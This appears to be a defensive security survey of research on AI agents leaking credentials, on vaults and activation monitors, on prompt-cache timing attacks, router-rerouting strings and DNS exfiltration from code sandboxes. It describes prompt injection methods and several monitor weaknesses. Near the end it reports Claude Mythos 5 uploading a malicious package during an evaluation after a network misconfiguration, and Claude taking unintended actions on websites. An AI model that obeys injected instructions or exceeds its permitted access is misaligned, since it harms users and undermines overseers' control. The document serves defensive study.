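| Model | Asked to sign in: leaked to a fake site | Asked to sign in: real task not done | Sorting an inbox: leaked to a fake site | Sorting an inbox: real task not done |
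|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

Leak rates in the inbox setting were low partly because some agents did very little. Opus 4.8 rarely leaked anything there, but it left almost nine in ten legitimate requests undone. The test didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

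Agents mostly failed to check where they were sending the information. When the user asked Opus 4.8 to sign in, it leaked the information in 9.4% of cases where the domain was misspelled, but in 90.6% of cases where the domain was correct and the connection was unencrypted. Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain and telling it to compare that with the destination cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%. A password manager that fills in a password only at a fixed, encrypted address makes the same comparison every time, without relying on the model's judgement.

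The fake sites in this test posed as ordinary login pages and didn't explicitly tell the agent to leak data. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, hid such instructions in the setup guides of software projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent private files to an outside server in up to 85% of runs. That model is now old, and newer ones vary widely. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. This is a reason to be careful about failover to cheaper models.

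An attacker who gets a user to install a malicious tool doesn't have to persuade the model. The tool has the agent's access to files, often including a credentials file. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) created 1,300 such tools covering 13 kinds of harm, including reading credential files and making requests with the stolen keys. They tested each tool in a closed environment with mock credentials and confirmed that it worked. Existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged harmless ones. The study didn't measure how often users install such tools.

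### Moving the key into a vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which sells the vault they tested. The vault stores a connector for each outside service, which contains the service's address, its key and the way to attach the key to a request. The agent's code can access only the connector's name, and a component outside its sandbox adds the key to requests to that service's address.

Sixteen checks run on the live product on September 27, 2026, used one connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. The checks searched for key material in the places where an agent, or malicious code running beside it, might find it.

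| Place checked | Result with the vault |
|---|---|
| Environment variables and the process's environment file | No key |
| Twelve common locations for credential files, and folders for mounted secrets | No files |
| Request headers as the agent's code prepared them | No key |
| Three outside services that send back whatever they receive | No key |
| OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered | OpenAI refused the request because it had no key |
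| Cloud metadata services | No response |

Authentication worked for GitHub, which recognised the account even though the agent's code contained no key. It failed for FRED because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't use the service. An operator therefore has to test each connector after moving its key.

The experiment had no comparison run without the vault. The paper gives before-and-after risk scores, but these are the researchers' own ratings, not measurements. The experiment therefore shows that the key was absent from the places they checked, but not how much of that was due to the vault.

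The experiment also tested only whether keys were present, not whether they could be stolen. It didn't cover redirects or DNS rebinding, which an attacker might use to make the vault send a key to the wrong server. The search relied on common key formats and suspicious variable names, so it could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. The vault also can't protect a key that a user pastes into the chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking text that looks like a key and offering the user a connector instead.

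*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compares a similar design, in which a separate program called a broker holds the keys, with two systems that give the agent the key directly. The researchers used scripted prompts to try to get agents to reveal an API key. The key leaked every time in the two direct systems and never leaked with the broker. Ordinary requests all succeeded, and the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to each web request.

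The 100% leak rate applies to those prompts, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents leak keys in normal use. The same test with SSH keys produced no leaks in any of the three systems, so that result doesn't show whether the broker helps protect SSH keys.

### Detecting a leak from inside the model

A vault can't keep every credential hidden from the model. An agent that repairs a configuration file may have to read the passwords in it, and many older applications still put credentials in the prompt. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to detect the theft of credentials the model can see.

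One part of it uses canary credentials, like those on the decoy servers but placed in the model's own context. A text detector raises an alarm if one appears in the output. Suppose the context contains m real credentials and k canaries, and the attacker takes one at random without being able to tell them apart. If the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then:

*chance of an alarm = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)*

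With one real credential, four canaries and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detecting the attacker is 79%. In nearly all the remaining cases, the attacker gets the real credential undetected. If the surrounding text shows which credential a tool uses, the attacker can avoid the canaries.

Text detectors can also miss a credential that the model encodes or paraphrases. Chauhan and Revankar therefore monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The monitor works before the model writes its first word:

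1. It records the activations in the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt. Activations at the credential itself wouldn't help, because in these models they can't reflect an instruction that comes later in the text.
2. It measures how far the activations are from those for a set of ordinary prompts.
3. A small neural network turns these distances into a score, and a high score triggers an alarm.

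The table gives results for attacks that weren't in the monitor's training data. "Full prototype" combines canaries, activations and a running estimate of how much the conversation has leaked.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% |
| Output filter | 55% | 8% |
| Activation monitor | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |
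| Prototype without activations | 71% | 0.8% |

Even a 1.8% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 prompts a day are attacks, the full prototype would catch about nine of them and raise about 180 false alarms. A person or a second model would have to sort through the alarms quickly.

The running estimate is meant to detect attackers who extract a credential a little at a time. It detected 90% of 50 synthetic conversations of this kind, while canaries alone detected 6%. It tends to miss short conversations that end before the estimate reaches its limit.

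The prototype doesn't monitor credentials passed in tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, because agents usually use credentials that way. A hijacked coding agent could put a key in a shell command, and the text detector wouldn't examine it. Chauhan and Revankar tested the activation monitor only on small open models, with at most eight billion parameters. Most customers of commercial models can't use such a monitor, because providers don't give them access to activations.

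Another experiment shows why high detection scores call for caution. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested activation monitors meant to detect injected instructions. Monitors trained in the usual way seemed nearly perfect in the usual test, but they also flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations with the injection removed, and 98% of harmless messages formatted like an attack. They had partly learned to recognise the point in a conversation where attacks usually appeared.

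Adding such harmless cases to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%, and the monitors still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. At their default setting, the retrained monitors caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text in applications absent from their training data. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who design their text to fool the monitor. Chauhan and Revankar measured false alarms on harmless prompts for similar tasks, which should reduce the problem, but they say others need to repeat their work.

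Keeping provider keys in a vault is clearly better than monitoring for leaks. No prompt can make a model reveal a key it never received, whereas a monitor has to recognise every new form of attack. Thieves have also tried stolen credentials within ten seconds, so an alarm that doesn't block the output will often come too late. Monitors are still worth having for secrets that the agent must read to do its job.

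### Misusing a key the agent can't read

A vault adds the key to the agent's requests, whoever controls the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare systems, puts all keys in a proxy beside the agent and acknowledges that an attacker who hijacks the agent can use the proxy. That attacker, or malicious code in the same sandbox, could delete a repository, for example. In their ratings, Kenney and colleagues reduced the risk posed by a pasted key from 25 to 4, but the risk posed by a key with too many rights only from 20 to 15.

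Jin and colleagues also tested misuse by prompting agents to contact forbidden addresses or run forbidden commands. Every attempt failed, even in the systems without a broker, so the test can't show whether the broker prevents misuse.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows how easily agents can be made to misuse an account without needing its password or key. Browser agents worked in a session where the user was already signed in. A short note on a page contained instructions to approve another party's access to the account, or to send the account's billing events to an outside address. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in all 73 runs, and in none of the 92 runs where the note was harmless. When Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorise such an approval, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

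Per-action limits check what a request would do as well as which service it goes to. For example, a GitHub connector could let an agent open pull requests in a repository but not make it public. Common agent software doesn't provide such limits by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, and found that all three restrict which tools an agent can use but don't check values such as the account that receives a refund.

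Hossen moved the check to the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of the approvals the user's task allows, and it rejects all others. With this check, the agents still followed the malicious note in all 70 runs, but the service rejected every request. In all five runs where the user named one account and the page asked for access to another, Haiku approved the wrong account, and the service rejected those approvals too.

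In the experiment, Hossen knew exactly what each task allowed. A company would have to work this out from ordinary requests without letting an attacker influence the result. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, uses rules that the operator writes, because an injection that misleads the model could also change any rules the model wrote.

Several other tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Sapien* (2026) points out that under the usual method, a failed attack doesn't show whether the limits worked, because the model may have ignored it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) had this problem because two recent models resisted all 20 attacks without any protection, so the limits could hardly improve the result. The limits did block seven suspicious tool calls, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

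Researchers can avoid the problem by supplying the malicious actions themselves. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) took the actions each attack needed and replayed them through a rule-based gateway. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted malicious tool calls into live agent runs, covering 609 combinations of task and attack. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy lacked a rule against combining certain actions.

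| Test | Unauthorised actions blocked | Legitimate work that still went through |
|---|---|---|
| Hossen | 70 of 70 | 73 of 73 runs |
| Mellafe Zuvic | 77 of 77 | 10 of 10 requests |
| *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* | 523 of 588 | All required actions in 91 of 97 tasks |
| *aiAuthZ* | 7 of 7 | 80% of tasks, down from 100% |

The perfect scores come from narrow tests in which it was clear what the agent was allowed to do. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, 29 of the 77 attempts came from a model that learned why each earlier attempt had failed, which makes the result stronger. The other 48, prepared in advance, exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate that let through a payment whose amount wasn't a valid number. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* tested a broader range of tasks, and about one attack in nine got through.

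Narrow permissions also limit what a compromised agent can do when another agent passes work to it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) simulated a compromised helper agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The helper could perform all of them with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with a broker that granted just the permissions its task required. The researchers chose the size of the system and used no live model, so the ratio between these figures means little. The more useful result is that the number of actions available to the helper depended on its task and didn't grow with the system.

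For a provider key, the injector can restrict the model, request size, rate and cost. Even with strict limits, a hijacked agent can misuse a permitted action, such as opening a pull request with harmful code. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend that a person approve transfers, deletions, publication and changes to live systems, even when the agent never sees a key.

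## Tests of cache separation, route selection and network limits

Credential injection hides the provider key from an agent, but it doesn't hide the agent's prompts from other users of the same service. It also doesn't stop outsiders from influencing which model answers or from using a hijacked agent to send out other data. Preventing these problems requires other protections, and researchers have tested several of them on real products.

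### Timing tests of prompt caches

Because a provider's prompt cache speeds up prompts with a familiar opening, a fast answer can tell one customer that another recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a test that needs only two accounts:

1. The first account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider spreads requests over several servers.
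2. The second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measures how long the first piece of the answer takes to arrive.
3. For comparison, the researchers also time prompts that are entirely new.
4. After 250 measurements of each kind, a statistical test compares the two sets of times.

No other customer would have sent the same random letters, so consistently faster answers in step 2 suggest that the first account's prompt was cached. The researchers set the threshold so that, without caching, each test had at most a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm.

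In September and October 2024, researchers ran timing tests on 17 providers and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching, not the chat model they tested. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. The count of eight is too low because the timing tests missed DeepSeek's cache, which DeepSeek's responses reported.

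The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

This attack can confirm a guessed prompt but doesn't reveal an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to extend it to recover prompts piece by piece but couldn't make it practical. One wrong piece invalidates every piece after it. Each guess also enters the cache, so a later fast response may be due only to the attacker's own earlier request.

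### Gateways that merge their customers' caches

Most providers now separate caches by account, but a gateway that sends all its users' calls with one provider key looks like a single account to the provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested how this affects cache separation on OpenRouter in November and December 2025, using one model from each of three providers.

| Provider | Two accounts calling the provider directly | Two OpenRouter customers using OpenRouter's key | Two OpenRouter customers using their own provider keys |
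|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in 100% of requests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, detected by timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

The OpenAI figure is well below Fahey's 50% detection threshold. It still counts as a leak, because two customers wouldn't send the same long random prompt by coincidence. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on November 14, 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after Fahey gave it access.

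The problem also affects gateways that organisations run themselves. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested LiteLLM and four other open-source gateways, and found that none assigns provider keys by customer unless an operator sets this up. Their test didn't need to measure response times, because OpenAI and Anthropic report how many tokens (the units in which models read text) came from the cache. Customer A sent a long prompt, customer B sent the same prompt, A repeated it, and B sent an unrelated one. With a shared OpenAI key, all five gateways returned cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. B could tell from the second count that somebody had already sent the prompt. The same leak occurred with Anthropic when the requests turned caching on.

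On OpenRouter, the researchers looked at 28 widely used models in the summer of 2026. They found sharing between customers on at least one route for 12 of them, which carried about a third of the traffic to the 28. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other four.

So in a company with its own gateway, separate virtual keys don't separate the teams' prompt caches. An employee in marketing, or an injected agent working there, could check whether the legal team had recently sent a particular document to a model. The check works only if the employee can reproduce the exact text from the start of the prompt, which is easier with coding agents because their prompts begin with long public instructions. Adding more provider keys to a shared pool can make the problem worse, because three of the five gateways choose a key separately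 for each request, which spreads every team's prompts over all the caches.

Separate provider keys help only if the provider keeps a separate cache for each. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two teams with their own keys in one organisation still share a cache. A company can give four teams separate caches by using workspaces on Anthropic's own service, but would need four organisations at OpenAI, which doesn't let customers create extra ones themselves. A public router with many thousands of customers can't get enough separate caches from either provider.

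The same researchers got further than Gu and colleagues in reading unknown text. Through a commercial router, they recovered eight consecutive words they had planted from a second account, choosing each from four known candidates. To cancel out the effect of their own guesses, they compared every result with a parallel series containing only those guesses. The attack took 128 requests, and control runs brought the total to 258. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the full procedure would take 98,370 requests, which a rate limit would probably stop. Some routes also report cached tokens only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-word matches. The realistic targets are therefore short entries with few possible values in a known template, rather than free text.

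### Separating caches without losing the savings

Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user and expected little loss of benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Coding agents have changed that, since everyone who uses the same agent sends the same instructions. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests with such instructions at the start, giving each user a separate cache made the modelled cost 2.3 to 3.1 times that of a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added 1.7% to 2.5%.

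A gateway can try to create this separation by labelling each request with a code derived from the customer's identity and a secret. In a test with OpenAI, customers shared cached prompts in all three trials without the label and in none with it, and each customer could still reuse its own prompts. But the label goes in a field that OpenAI provides for routing requests to servers, not for controlling access, so OpenAI doesn't guarantee the separation. The gateway also has to pass the label on, and LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the field in the version tested.

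Even perfect separation between accounts leaves requests within an account exposed to one another. Sun and Xiao (2026) argue in *Isonomy* that this matters for agents, because an injected instruction could make one agent probe for prompts that other agents sent with the same key. Their system lets all requests share a cache, but it delays any answer that reuses someone else's work until about when that answer would have been ready without the cache. The provider still saves computation, and an attacker learns almost nothing from the response time.

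With the defence, the attacker's advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). This means that an attacker who could tell a cached prompt from a new one up to 99% of the time would now be right at most about 54% of the time. At full load, the servers kept 98.4% of the throughput they had with unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5% when each account had its own cache. The provider must also report and bill reused tokens as if they were new, because the token counts would otherwise reveal which prompts were cached. Only the operator of the model servers can install this defence, so customers of a commercial API have to wait for the provider to do so.

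Gateways' response caches, which store whole answers, carry an extra risk if they match prompts by meaning instead of exact wording. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker can craft text that such a cache wrongly matches to an unrelated prompt, so that one user receives an answer generated for another. If an agent receives the answer, it could contain a command. Besides separating the teams' caches, an operator can prevent this attack by requiring exact matches for agents' requests.

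### Text that changes which model answers

In gateways that choose the model automatically, a small program called the router scores each prompt's difficulty and sends prompts above a threshold to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, searched for short strings of text that raise this score. The strings look like gibberish, and one string works on many questions. Telling the router that a question was difficult didn't work well.

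The researchers first attacked four open-source routers whose scores they could see. Across three sets of test questions, their strings moved 73% to 100% of the cheap model's questions to the expensive one. They then tried strings developed on one router against another, as an attacker without inside knowledge would have to do. On multiple-choice questions, these strings succeeded 16% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair of routers.

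Against commercial services, they used 40 strings developed on the open-source routers and a set of 72 questions.

| Router | Questions it normally sent to the expensive model | Cheap-model questions that moved | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | About 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter's automatic choice | 4% | All of them with 9 of the strings, none with the other 31 | More than 8 times as high when they moved |

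When an attacker gets requests routed to a more expensive model, the service's owner pays the difference in price, while the answers stay as good or improve. An attacker might do this to run up a competitor's bill, or to get the expensive model's answers from a service that charges for cheap ones.

The possible damage depends on how much the router normally saves. Let s be the share of questions that normally go to the expensive model, and r its price as a multiple of the cheap model's. If answers are about equally long, then:

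*largest increase in the bill = r / (s × r + 1 − s)*

If the expensive model costs ten times as much as the cheaper one, an attack can raise the bill to about 1.8 times its normal level when the router usually sends 49% of calls to the expensive model, and to about 7.4 times when it usually sends 4%. A budget based on the router's usual savings can therefore run out quickly during an attack.

These tests used models and services from 2024, but later work has found the same weakness. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a newer attack that trains an imitation of the target router and uses it to develop the added text. In *HyDRA* (2026), the developers of a production router tested it with five simple kinds of added text. Human reviewers judged that a cheap model was still suitable for 28 of 30 altered prompts, so sending those to an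 expensive model would waste money. The developers list this as a weakness they still have to fix.

An attacker can also try to push questions toward the weaker model, which is more dangerous when that model refuses fewer harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested this on the same four open-source routers. On one router, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. On the other three, the best attack raised it by only 7 to 14 percentage points. On the most vulnerable router, the score on a set of school maths problems also fell from 38 to 15 out of 100. Pushing questions to the weaker model was generally harder than pushing them to the stronger one, probably because any strange added text makes a prompt look more complex.

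### Defences for the choice of model

Shafran and colleagues tested whether a filter could detect questions altered with gibberish. The filter used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model. For one router, it caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When the researchers changed their search to prefer more natural strings, the same filter caught none, but the attack became less effective. On multiple-choice questions, for example, its success rate against that router fell from 90% to 59%.

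Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on examples of normal and altered prompts. It caught all the existing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged a few percent of normal prompts. Before an operator relies on it, the detector needs to be tested against attacks designed to evade it, because the perplexity filter also looked good until somebody designed one. Asking a second model to check or rephrase each prompt might work better but could cost as much as the router saves.

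Another option is to watch for users whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often. An attacker on a public service can avoid this check by opening new accounts. The check should work better in a company's own gateway, where an administrator issues every virtual key and can give each one a budget for the expensive model.

The most reliable defence is for the gateway to choose the model from the team's settings and the type of task, so that text added to a prompt can't affect the choice. The company loses some savings on mixed workloads, where easy and hard questions arrive with the same key. To keep those savings, it can let the router use the prompt but choose only among approved destinations, as with failover. An attacker can then do little more than waste money.

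### Data that left sandboxes through name lookups

Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported that data hidden in DNS lookups could leave code sandboxes from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each sandbox blocked web connections but allowed DNS lookups.

| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter | Reported September 1, 2025; Amazon withdrew its first fix in November; disclosed publicly March 16, 2026; fixed April 15, 2026 |
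| Claude's code sandbox | Reported November 28, 2025; closed by December 12; reopened by a later software release; reported again May 29, 2026 |
| ChatGPT's code sandbox | Fixed February 20, 2026; disclosed publicly March 30, 2026 |

Amazon had advertised its sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026) showed that code in the sandbox could send out data and receive commands through DNS lookups. Amazon had left lookups on so that the sandbox could reach its S3 storage service. In December 2025, Amazon decided to change the documentation instead of the product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that Amazon considered the behaviour intended. Amazon fixed the flaw a month after the public disclosure, seven and a half months after the first report.

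The harm from such a leak depends on what the sandbox can read. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in Amazon's starter kit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. If the organisation kept its provider keys in that secret store, a hijacked interpreter with this role could have sent them out, even though the agent did not need them. A role limited to one bucket would have made the same flaw much less serious.

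BeyondTrust demonstrated the AgentCore DNS leak with its own test data and doesn't report any theft from a customer. The OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence by classifying the case as an actual security breach rather than a potential risk.

Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* reports that the sandbox's proxy correctly refused web requests, but only after the sandbox had looked up the domain name. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a Google Drive document, and hidden instructions in the document made Claude leak an earlier chat message. Anthropic fixed this within two weeks, and a retest confirmed the fix. Months later, the researcher tried again and found the leak had returned, which Anthropic already knew from someone else's report. Zenity Labs doesn't give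 a date for the second fix.

The ChatGPT case had the same cause. Claw Times, summarising work by Check Point Research, reports that attackers could have extracted users' uploaded files and conversations.

A network limit can also fail because of a configuration error. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which such an error gave Anthropic's models internet access, although they had been told they had none. During one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. An allowlist that included all of PyPI's subdomains would have permitted the upload, but a download-only mirror would have blocked it.

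Anthropic has since added a second check that doesn't depend on the network settings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models that unexpectedly get internet access, stops the task before the next action runs and alerts a person. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

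In both BeyondTrust's and Zenity Labs' tests, the network limits blocked ordinary web connections from the sandbox, and only DNS lookups got out. As the Amazon case shows, vendors hesitate to block these lookups because software inside the sandbox often needs them to reach permitted services. A proxy that looks up permitted names on the sandbox's behalf avoids that conflict.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

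Even if an organisation blocks lookups and permits connections only to its model provider, an internet provider or another user of the same network can see the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces, which vary by topic. A router's operator can see the same information with AEGIS.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise topics from these patterns and tested them on 28 models from major providers. The programs often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how often the conversations they flag are on the target topic. In a harder test, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic, the program found 5% to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering for many models, without flagging any others.

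The attack reveals the topic but not the words, and the observer must first choose the topic and train a program to detect it. A government could still use the attack to find people who ask about a banned subject, and a competitor could use it to learn whether a company's lawyers are discussing a merger.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding to each piece of the answer, sending several pieces together, and inserting fake pieces. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. An application that doesn't need to show an answer as it is generated can request it all at once. That should remove the pattern of pieces, although the answer's total length and the time it took remain visible.

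A shared gateway helps a little, because an observer outside the company sees traffic from the gateway and can't easily tell which employee sent a given prompt. *Whistledown* (2025), which describes a privacy system with such a gateway, warns that pooling users' traffic removes only some of the risk. Full protection would require padding, constant processing times and an anonymity network, all of which would slow the service considerably. Anyone watching the internal network can also still see each employee's connection to the gateway.

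### Implementation faults and limits of the design

A leak points to a fault if the protection would have stopped it when working as described, and to a gap in the design if not.

| Protection | What got past it | Fault or gap | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes advertised or set up to block outside connections | Data in name lookups | Fault | Lookups only through the proxy |
| Evaluations without internet access | Connections through a wrongly configured network | Fault | A separate firewall around the whole environment |
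| Provider's cache separation between accounts | Signs of other customers' prompts behind a shared gateway key | Gap | Provider accounts or workspaces with separate caches |
| Cache separation between accounts | Signs of other agents' prompts in the same account | Gap | Separation or delayed answers for each request |
| Router that judges the prompt | Added text that changes the choice | Gap | A choice based on team and task, with a budget |
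| Allowlist and encryption | The topic, inferred from sizes and timing | Gap | Padding and steadier timing, at a cost in speed |

The cache sharing that Gu and colleagues found in 2024 is harder to classify as a fault. Some providers may have shared caches deliberately to save money, and those that hadn't promised separation didn't break any rule. But the effect on customers was the same as that of a fault, and providers could fix it by changing who shared a cache.

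A vendor can fix a fault without changing the design, but a later release can bring it back, as happened with Claude's sandbox. An organisation that relies on a sandbox should test it after every update, for example by checking whether a DNS lookup from inside the sandbox reaches a domain it owns. Such tests don't help with gaps in the design. Even an allowlist that works perfectly lets through encrypted answers whose traffic patterns can reveal their topic, so an organisation that needs to hide even the topic of its work has to change how it sends prompts or run the model on its own network.
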